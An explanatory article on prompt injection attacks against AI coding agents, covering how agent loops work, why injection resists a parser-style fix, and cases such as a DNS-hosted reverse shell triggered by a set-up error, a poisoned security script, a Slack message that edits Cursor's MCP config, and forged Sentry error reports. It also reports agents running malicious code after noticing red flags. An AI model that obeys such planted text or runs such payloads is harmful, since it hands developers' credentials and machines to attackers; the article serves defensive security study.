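# Attacks on AI coding agents and whether they can be provably prevented

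## How coding agents work and what a proof of security could cover

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it has finished a programming task. Examples include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user has never met, such as a repository's contributors or whoever filed the bug report. The agent usually runs commands with the privileges of the developer who started it. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in text the agent is likely to read, hoping it will carry them out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

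Vendors and academics have responded to these attacks with filters, special training and, more recently, designs that come with a security proof. How much a proof helps depends on what it proves, which is easiest to see by looking at how the agent's loop works.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in an authentication module. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, first puts this request into a longer prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of that prompt for Codex: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, the working directory and the shell, and finally the request. All the text the model receives at one step is called its context.

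The model can only produce text, so to open a file or start a process it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the model would probably first call the shell tool to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The output shows which assertion failed and in which file, so the model calls a tool to read that file, and the harness appends its contents. The model then makes calls to edit the code and rerun the tests. When the tests pass, it writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the turn. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

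In Codex each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, unchanged, at its start. A sentence that came in with the third file is still there at the fortieth step, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced it with a condensed version. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's part of a step as

a<sub>t</sub> ~ f( · | p, Tr<sub>t−1</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>)

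where f is the model, p the user's request, Tr<sub>t−1</sub> the record of all earlier actions and their results, and M<sub>t</sub> whatever memory the agent keeps between sessions. The model draws its next action a<sub>t</sub> from a probability distribution that depends on all three together. The formula has no separate term for who wrote which part.

The model proposes actions and the harness carries them out. A defender can therefore modify the model to change what it proposes, or modify the harness to refuse some of the proposals.

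### Where strangers' text gets in

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes how the same task goes wrong. An attacker has planted a test fixture (supporting data or code for the tests), either as a contributor to the repository or through a compromised dependency. When the tests run, the fixture prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the build will work again once the agent puts the new key into a source file. The attacker knows the new key, so if the agent obeys and the developer commits the change, the attacker can forge login tokens. The notice mentions no secrets file or suspicious download, and the file it names is an ordinary source file in the module the developer asked the agent to repair.

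Bouras and colleagues classify inputs as trusted or untrusted by their origin. In a session that a developer starts, the trusted inputs are the developer's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings. Anything from the working repository or a command's output is untrusted. They test five such untrusted entry points, and other work on coding assistants adds issues, pull requests and connected services. Many of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools and data sources to a model.

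| Entry point | How it reaches the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | The agent opens it to learn about the project | Any contributor to the repository |
| Rule file, such as AGENTS.md | The harness loads it automatically as instructions | Any contributor to the repository |
| Skill file (a reusable prompt for one kind of job) | The agent loads it when the job comes up | Contributors, or whoever published the skill |
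| Source comments and docstrings | The agent reads the file they are in | Contributors, and authors of dependencies |
| Tool output | The harness appends whatever a command prints | Whoever wrote the code that ran or the page it fetched |
| Issues and pull requests | The agent fetches them from the hosting service | On a public project, often anyone with an account |
| Connected services | Tool descriptions and results enter with the tools | The service's publisher, and anyone whose content it returns |

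Rule files stand out in this list because they are supposed to contain instructions. A README may also contain some, such as how to run the tests. An agent that refused every instruction from a repository would be of little use to a programmer.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is older than today's coding agents. Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison, who began using the term "prompt injection" that September, credits the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining it on 13 May.

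At that stage people mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, who would type something to make an application disregard its developer's instructions. This is called direct injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described indirect injection, in which the user is the victim and the attacker only has to place text where the application will later retrieve it. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against code-completion engines, hiding the text for the latter in code imported from public repositories. They also described two-stage injections, in which the attacker uses a short text to tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

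Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The comparison was partly figurative for a completion engine that only suggests the next few lines, but it is close to literal for an agent with a shell, which can run commands.

The distinction blurs in one of their cases, where a user copies a snippet containing a hidden instruction from a web page and pastes it into the chat. A stranger wrote the text, but it arrives through the trusted channel, so any defence that assigns trust by channel will mislabel it.

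A workable definition of an attack must also exclude harmless instructions in data, such as those in an ordinary README. Earlier definitions counted any data that contained a prompt as an attack. Siu and colleagues count an indirect injection only when the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give one and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In a direct injection, an authorised user gives an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, such as the system prompt. Under these definitions, whether an action is part of an attack depends on its circumstances. The same request to delete a file can be routine cleanup in one session and sabotage in another, so a filter that looks only at the words must misclassify one of them.

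### The confused deputy

Operating systems had a similar problem decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

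The code that wrote the debugging output had no bug. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having some authority from the user and some from the system, with no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics. The billing file's name alone would not give access to it.

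A coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. The harness runs with the user's privileges, and the model names the files and commands it uses them on. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" when naming a file or command is enough to act on it. The developer in the example wanted the agent to repair a test, but because the process runs with her privileges, it may also be able to read her private keys or push to the company's repository.

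A coding agent is harder to protect this way than the Tymshare compiler. The programmer who wrote the compiler knew which line of code saved statistics and which served the user, and capabilities gave him a way to specify this. In a coding agent, the model decides at run time what each action is for, and an attacker's text can influence that decision. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He advises designers to assume that the model will be confused and to limit what it can do when that happens, using safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model.

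### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

His title refers to an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. A website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the language of the database, the database executes the addition as part of the command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder where the visitor's text belongs. The database determines the structure of the command before it binds the text to the placeholder, so it treats even malicious text as a value.

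This works because a parser can use SQL's grammar to decide which characters are command and which are data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no grammar that separates the two, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. "Run the migration script before the tests" is an order in a user's request, documentation in a README and possibly an attack in an issue. No parser can tell these apart, because the wording is the same in all three.

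Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. Codex gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant), and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. The model learns to respect that weight in training and may do so nearly always, whereas the database's parser enforces a rule. David C makes the same point by explaining that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the tokens so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. His argument is based on how current models work, and whether anyone can turn it into an impossibility theorem is a separate question.

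The comparison also fails for coding work because a database can store a visitor's text without letting it affect anything else, while a coding agent has to act on the data it reads. This would be true even if the model could separate instructions from data perfectly. To fix the failing test, the agent has to use the test's output to decide which file to edit and how. Narisetty and colleagues count tasks in which untrusted text must drive a consequential action as the deepest open problem for defences outside the model.

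### The attacks on coding assistants, sorted

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) systematises this field using 78 sources selected from 183 search results. It classifies attacks by delivery, modality and propagation. Delivery is the route into the agent, which can be the user's input (direct), content such as repositories and web pages (indirect), or the protocols that connect tools. Modality is the form of the attack, which can be plain text, an image, a sound, or code whose meaning misleads the agent without an explicit command (semantic). Propagation is what happens afterwards. Some attacks end with a single action, some persist by changing the agent's settings or memory, and some spread to other repositories or agents.

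Each attack is classified on every dimension. The planted test fixture would be indirect in delivery, textual in modality and single-shot in propagation. If the notice had told the agent to alter its own rule file, the propagation would be persistent instead. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the categories overlap somewhat. For instance, a malicious tool description arrives through a protocol but usually works through the meaning of its text.

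The paper's abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while its list of contributions gives 31 and 12. The discrepancy barely affects the classification, but it is a reason not to rely on the totals.

The abstract also reports that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences when the attacker adapts to them. Maloyan and Namiot ran no replications and took their rates mainly from three sources: a benchmark of attacks through MCP, a collection of more than thirty vulnerabilities in AI programming environments, and a study of adaptive attacks on published defences. These do not measure the same thing. A collection of vulnerabilities has no success rate, since nobody counts the attempts that failed. The benchmark's figure of over 85% is the share of attacks that compromised at least one of the platforms. If there were five platforms and every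 attack worked on exactly one of them, that figure would be 100%, but the chance that a given attack works on a given platform would be 20%.

The adaptive study is the right kind of evidence for the claim in the abstract, but the table that Maloyan and Namiot draw from it covers only six detection systems. Attack success rates against them range from 78% to 93%, and only three are above 85%. The pooled figure supports the conclusion that defences which looked nearly perfect in their own evaluations did badly against attackers who took them into account. It doesn't measure how likely a particular developer's agent is to be hijacked in a given month, and it can't be used to rank products. Because the literature search ended in December 2025, the figure also can't be used to judge the models of 2026.

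### Three kinds of claim

Part of the trouble with that number is that people quote different kinds of security claims side by side. Three kinds are worth distinguishing for coding agents: a measured attack success rate, a guarantee about what the model will do, and a guarantee about which effects can occur.

A security claim means little unless it specifies what the attacker can know and do, and the literature does not agree on this. Siu and colleagues assume an attacker who can manipulate prompts, tool results and memory and observe the agent's behaviour, but who typically does not know the exact internal security policies. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole design, including the defence, and keeps revising the attack. In neither case can the attacker modify the model or the harness. A defence that is secure against the first attacker may depend on secrecy,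 which is unreliable for open-source tools.

A measured attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker's goal was reached. Anyone reporting one should say which model and harness they tested, what counted as success (a bad proposal from the model, or a command that ran), whether the attacks were fixed in advance, and how many tries the attacker had. The number of tries can greatly change the result. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, under adaptive attack in coding environments: 4.7% success with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the first figure would imply about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because some scenarios resist attack much better than others, and nobody could have predicted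 this from the one-attempt figure. A success rate is evidence only about the attacks tested, and an untested attack could succeed more often.

A guarantee about the model's behavior is more ambitious. For every text in some class that an attacker could plant, the model would not act on the planted instructions, or would do so with probability at most ε. The claim must specify the class of texts, the exact version of the model and how the harness samples from it. If ε is above zero, the claim must also limit the number of attempts, because the bound on the chance that at least one succeeds rises to kε after k attempts. If ε is 0.001, the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

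A proof of security must also define what it means for an agent to act on a planted instruction, which is hard. Siu and colleagues say one would need to know which input led to the action, where that input came from, and whether the action serves the user's objective. They present these tests as ideal functions, as in cryptographic theory, and acknowledge that perfect implementations may not exist. In the running example, the agent might edit the key file because the repair requires it or because it followed the instruction planted in the fixture, and the two edits can look the same from outside. Narisetty and colleagues argue that no amount of training or filtering inside the model can support such a guarantee, because the model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data. They add that these defences do not always fail and are still useful as one layer among several.

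A guarantee about effects means that the harness will carry out only the tool calls that a policy permits, whatever text the attacker plants and whatever calls the model proposes. It therefore holds even if the attacker fully controls what the model proposes, but it assumes that the attacker cannot alter the enforcement of the policy.

The assumptions are about ordinary software and can be checked. Bouras and colleagues assume that every effect passes through the check, that the permissions are stored where the model cannot change them, that the code comparing a call with a permission is correct, and that the harness fixes the permissions before it reads anything untrusted. Real products can fail to meet the first assumption without having a bug. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits,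 so a theorem about the sandbox would not cover those tools.

Such a guarantee is also limited by the quality of the policy. An agent repairing an authentication module probably needs permission to edit the module's files, and if the key file is one of them, the policy permits the attacker's edit. Two permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, such as reading a confidential file and then writing its contents somewhere public. The check doesn't cover a misleading summary addressed to the developer, because the summary isn't a tool call. Permission to run the tests also allows the project's own code to run, because the test runner pytest imports the project's modules. Anyone who can write to those modules can therefore have code executed without manipulating the model. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox around the whole process to handle that case.

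## Unfamiliar repositories that take control of the agent

A developer who clones an unfamiliar project usually has to run some of its code, such as an installer, a set-up script or the test suite, before she can do much with it. If she gives the job to an agent, the agent runs that code with her privileges. In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers used this to run their own programs through Claude Code and, in one case, Codex. Neither attack exploited a bug in the agent, and the commands the agent ran looked harmless.

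### A set-up error whose fix opens a shell

0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, published one of these attacks in June. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether an attacker who controls only a public GitHub repository could run code on the machine of anyone who opens it with Claude Code.

The repository looks like a small deployment tool. Its set-up notes have two steps: install the required Python packages, then run an initialisation command. Until someone runs that command, the tool stops with an error message that includes it, as many legitimate packages do. The command starts a shell script that looks up a configuration value in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The value is in a TXT record, where a domain's owner can store free text. The script runs that text as a shell command.

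The developer asks Claude Code to get the project running. The agent reads the notes, installs the packages and tries the tool, which fails. It then runs the command from the error message, as it would for any routine error. The attacker's DNS record contains a reverse shell, a command that connects the developer's machine to the attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands as her. Her terminal shows only that the platform is initialising and that the environment is ready. Meanwhile, the attacker can read her API keys and cloud credentials and install a permanent way back in.

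The payload is stored in a DNS record, not in the repository. A code reviewer finds a script that looks up a setting, and network monitoring records an ordinary DNS lookup. The record's text is encoded, so it doesn't match the usual signature of a reverse shell. The script fetches the payload after the agent has issued the command, so the payload never enters the agent's context. The attacker can also replace the payload by editing the DNS record, which leaves no new commit to inspect.

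Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in claiming that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch this. The script has a line that executes whatever a remote server returns, a well-known danger sign that a scanner could have a rule for. But nobody can tell from the repository what the line will execute. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give the model version, permission settings or number of attempts, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

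### A security review that runs the malware

The developer in that example wanted to run the project. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack on someone who wants to find out whether a project is safe.

Milanov and Khlaaf started with a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a short passage to its README recommending a script, `security.sh`, as a useful check before submitting changes. The script refers to three popular code-checking tools, but it also starts a compiled program that contains the payload. They placed a harmless source file with a matching name beside that program, so that the program would look like its compiled version. They had observed that Claude Code often disassembles a program (translates it back into readable machine instructions) before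 running it, so they copied pieces of text from the harmless source into the malicious program. Nothing in geopy's own code uses any of these files.

They then asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder. It read the README, examined the script and the files behind it, judged them safe and ran the script without asking for approval. The attack worked in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf had written it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

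In some runs the models came close to discovering the attack. Sonnet 5 noted that the program and its supposed source weren't part of the official geopy repository, and Opus 4.8 noted that the two didn't match. Both models ran the program anyway. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the source code contained any prompt injections, neither found them.

The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, planted a cruder attack, an instruction for agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected and stopped it, but some other agents did not. The passage in the geopy README contains no such instruction and would look normal in a real project.

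Milanov and Khlaaf report repeating the attack successfully "numerous times" but give no success rate. The Hacker News (2026) found no reports of anyone using it outside the laboratory. Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies, although the work fell outside their disclosure policies. The companies had not replied to a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared. The companies' technical documentation does explain much about why the agents could run the script unasked.

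### How the two products decide what needs approval

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions instead. The agent can read and search files without asking, and it can edit files within the project, where version control lets the developer review the changes. It can also do whatever the user has specifically allowed. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a classifier, a second language model that approves or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then takes longer to reconsider any action it would block.

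The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and all tool output. Anthropic designed it this way so that neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's text could influence the decision. Suppose malicious text on a web page leads the agent to try to send the user's passwords to a stranger's server. The classifier can block that call without seeing the page, because the user never asked for it. A separate probe scans tool output for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one.

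Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its effect rather than the wording of the command. If the agent writes a malicious script and runs it, the classifier can evaluate the script, because the agent wrote it through a tool call. But if the script came with the repository, the agent reads it as tool output, which the harness removes before the classifier decides. In Friendly Fire, the classifier would therefore have received a request for security testing and a command to run a script called `security.sh`, which seems to fit the request.

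Anthropic's default rules don't make clear whether the classifier would block the 0DIN attack. One rule blocks code cloned from external repositories, but by default the classifier trusts the repository the user is working in, and a freshly cloned project can fit both descriptions. The attack began by installing packages, and an exception lets the agent do this when the project lists them as dependencies.

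Codex, by contrast, has a sandbox enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically limits commands to the current workspace and has network access turned off by default. Commands that stay within those limits need no approval. If the agent asks to go beyond them, auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720.

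OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and relevant tool output. It can also inspect files, though it rarely does. It could therefore discover what a repository's script contains, but unlike Anthropic's classifier, it is also exposed to the attacker's text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

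Milanov and Khlaaf don't specify whether the Friendly Fire script ran inside Codex's sandbox, which makes the Codex result harder to interpret. The Hacker News reports that the script ran directly on the host without a sandbox, while OpenAI describes the sandbox as the default. If the script ran inside the sandbox, the command never went through auto-review, and the payload should have had no network access and little access to anything outside the workspace. If it ran outside, auto-review must have approved it, which would be much more serious.

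In July, users had to turn these modes on. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has also given the classifier more information, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its list of additions does not mention the contents of scripts that a command runs.

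### A command's text and its effect

Both attacks exploit the same gap. What a command does depends on the command itself, c, the files on the machine when it runs, F, and any replies it gets from the network, N:

effect = run(c, F, N)

Claude Code's classifier receives the command c and whatever parts of the files F the agent wrote during the session. Codex's reviewer may have more of F. Neither has the network content N, because the command hasn't yet contacted the network. Identical instructions to run the test suite can therefore be routine in one repository and steal credentials in another.

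In June 2026, Anthropic found that 43% of active users of the command-line version had pre-approved every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent run any program written in that language. Another 5% had pre-approved all shell commands. Auto mode suspends these approvals, so the commands at least reach the classifier.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a set-up command will actually run, including its scripts and anything they fetch. Showing the script would have helped in their example, since a developer could have noticed that it executes text from the internet. Showing the DNS record would help less, because the attacker controls it and could provide a harmless value when the harness checks and a malicious one when the script runs. To prevent this, the harness would have to save the value it checked and make the script use that copy. If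 the command runs a test suite, the developer might have to read most of the project and its dependencies before every run.

Compiled programs are even harder to check, as the copied text in Friendly Fire shows. Computability theory also shows that no procedure can correctly predict the behaviour of every program. If a reviewer refused every program it didn't fully understand, the agent could hardly install or test anything. A sandbox limits what a program can affect, so its behaviour doesn't have to be predicted, although Milanov and Khlaaf point out that Claude Code's sandbox has had vulnerabilities.

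Automatic approval works better when the danger is visible in the call. Anthropic's original classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions with no attacker involved. OpenAI's reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injections involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or external uploads. The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which product is better.

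An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs does compare them, using 72 injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But even without an approval step, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had little left to prevent. The attacks were meant to cause actions such as data theft or fraud, and Anthropic's account mentions no scenario in which a repository's own script contains the payload.

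### How often poisoned repositories succeed

The best-known measurement is older. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot by poisoning rule files, which developers often download from public collections. They took rule files from a popular collection, added an instruction to run a particular command, and paired the files with small GitHub projects. Their 314 payloads came from Atomic Red Team, an open library of tests for security software, and covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. They removed words such as "steal" from the payload descriptions and put each description into the same template, which presented the command as a compulsory first step for debugging.

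Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84% across the configurations Liu and colleagues tested, which used Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful if the editor ran the unauthorised command. The goals ranged from gathering system information to stealing credentials, and one payload only listed the environment variables, so 84% is not a rate of successful theft. The researchers also set the editors to run commands without confirmation, so the figures measure how often 2025 models followed one style of instruction with no other safeguard in place.

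Recent models resist obvious injected instructions much better than earlier ones. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks found on GitHub against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction, while the fifth, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five. The test ran each attack only once per model, and Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, so part of its resistance came from not answering. Attacks through rule files remain a problem for the code that agents write, and *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports high success rates for optimised attacks.

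Resisting instructions doesn't help much if the agent runs malicious code as part of its job. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* by adding secret-stealing code to 20 real projects. They put the code either directly in a configuration or test file, or in a separate script that the file starts. Across 1,920 runs, they gave Codex with GPT-5.4 four kinds of task and varied the wording of the request and the accompanying rules. They counted an attack as successful if the secret reached their server.

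| What the user asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent was also least likely to warn the user when running tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it treats test files as tools to use, whereas it has to read and select code to fix a bug. GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code were also most vulnerable when running tests, though their overall rates differed.

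Explicit security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code, led to more warnings but no clear fall in successful attacks. The warning often came after the code had run. Short, vague requests were somewhat safer than ordinary ones, but the explanation is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest in one place that the agent did less and in another that it explored more and found the poisoned files. They ran each combination only once and kept the attacks fixed, so the measured success rates don't account for an attacker who can keep trying.

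### Would a developer have been compromised too?

One could object that a developer who followed the same README would also have been compromised. This is largely true of the 0DIN attack, because its set-up notes are ordinary instructions for people, and most developers who got the error would probably run the suggested command. The attack may not even count as an injection under Siu and colleagues' definition, which requires an instruction from a source with no authority to give one. A user who asks an agent to set up a project has arguably given the set-up notes some authority. In the test-running experiment, a developer who simply ran the poisoned tests would presumably have lost the secret more often than the agent did.

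Human approval is not a strong alternative either. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support its new default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The dangerous commands were recognisable from their text, so the study doesn't show how well humans or auto mode would handle a harmless-looking command that starts a malicious script.

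The reply is much less convincing for Friendly Fire. Someone who requests a security review hasn't yet decided to trust the project, and a careful reviewer would not run an unknown program on a machine that holds her credentials. The request for "security testing" did give the agent some latitude to run programs. But a human reviewer who noticed that a program didn't match its supposed source would normally report the mismatch, whereas Opus 4.8 detected it and ran the program. Milanov and Khlaaf add that some organisations could have agents check software updates automatically. A poisoned update could then compromise the checking system before any developer had read the README.

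The AI Now Institute concludes that changes to the model can't fix this. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted data while it can execute arbitrary code or access security-critical systems, even with human oversight. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that training won't solve the problem but doesn't think this rules out AI agents for defensive security. He blames combining untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process protected only by a classifier.

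The experiment supports his narrower conclusion better. Milanov and Khlaaf attacked only agents that could execute code. An agent that could only read code could still be misled into calling geopy safe, but it couldn't have run `security.sh`. It also couldn't run the library's tests, which many users want as part of a security review.

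## Messages, issues and error reports that become commands

A poisoned repository affects only people who download it. Many coding agents also read from services a team uses every day, such as a chat workspace, an issue tracker or a crash log. Outsiders can often write to these services, which lets an attacker reach an agent working on a project the attacker has never touched.

### A Slack message that starts a program

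The code editor Cursor connects to outside services through MCP servers. Many of these servers run on the developer's own machine, and Cursor keeps the commands that start them in a configuration file, `mcp.json`. Anyone who can add an entry to that file can therefore run a command on that machine. Abu (2025) showed in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that a stranger could add an entry by posting in Slack. Abu's team at Aim Labs named the vulnerability CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135).

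In the demonstration, the developer has connected Cursor to Slack, and the attacker posts a message in a public channel. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* reports that an ordinary request to summarise Slack messages triggers the attack. Cursor fetches the messages, and the attacker's text enters the context as tool output and leads the model to "improve" `mcp.json` by adding a server. Cursor writes the edit to disk before showing it to the developer as a suggestion, and it starts any new server in the file at once, so the command runs before she can accept or reject the edit. Abu's command only created an empty file, but it could have been any command the developer could run.

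Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025 and Cursor merged a patch the next day. The patch was released in version 1.3 on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2025). In the narrower official description, reproduced in RedGem's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files*, Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing dotfile (a settings file whose name or folder starts with a dot) but not before creating a new one, and a later version, 1.3.9, fixed this.

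Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes the injection as a separate vulnerability that an attacker could chain with this one. The patch does not fix the injection. The Slack message still enters the context and the model may still propose the edit, but the developer now has to approve it, which helps only if she reads the request.

Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* lists a second flaw, published in October 2025, in the check meant to guard `mcp.json`. The check was case-sensitive, but many Windows and Mac file systems are not, so an injected instruction could get past it by changing the capitalisation of the file name. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

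### Harness faults that need no injection

CurXecute combined an injection with an ordinary software fault, but such a fault can also be enough for an attack without an injection. Check Point Research found one in Cursor, known as MCPoison, that involved the same kind of configuration file. An attacker who could commit to a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with a malicious one. Because the colleague had already approved the entry, Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again every time the colleague reopened the project.

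The obvious remedy is to store what the user approved and ask again if it changes. Codex now does this for hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in an agent's session. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex 0.129.0 and later versions compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's exact definition and skip the hook until the user has reviewed that definition. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt. The hash does not cover the scripts a hook refers to, so an attacker could change a script without changing the definition.

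Datadog Security Labs then looked for ways to get the same result without a hook, and found one each in Codex and Claude Code. A project's Codex configuration can define an MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the user trusted the folder. In Claude Code, a project's settings can change PATH, the list of directories in which the operating system looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup to learn about the repository. The repository put one of its own directories first in the list, so Claude Code ran the attacker's program of the same name instead. That program passed the request on to the real Git, so the session continued normally. In both products, the attacker's code ran before the developer typed a prompt.

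Attackers already use related methods. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened the project.

Running code from a trusted folder may not be a fault, since both products tell users to open only repositories they trust. But the vendors could close either route by changing ordinary code. Codex could require separate approval for project servers, and Claude Code could start Git from a fixed location. A general ban on dangerous settings would be harder, because any program can execute the contents of a setting. Engineers can still test whether a particular fix works, and text in a README can't undo a working fix.

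### Error reports that anyone can send

Agentjacking, an attack that Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026, uses Sentry and doesn't depend on a fault in the harness. Sentry is a popular service that collects crash reports from applications. When a web page fails, the visitor's browser sends the report, so the site's JavaScript has to contain a key for submitting it. The key, called a DSN, lets anyone submit reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

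*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the steps. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and uses it to send Sentry an invented error. Some of the error's fields contain formatting marks, so when Sentry's MCP server passes them on, the attacker's text has a section headed "Resolution" and looks the same as Sentry's own guidance. When a developer later asks her agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report and runs the recommended command, which executes the attacker's package. The package has the developer's privileges and can read her cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

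The attacker never contacts the developer and needs no stolen password. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors, with users ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither The Next Web nor Muncaster explains how many attempts that figure covers or which models the agents used. All the numbers come from Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents.

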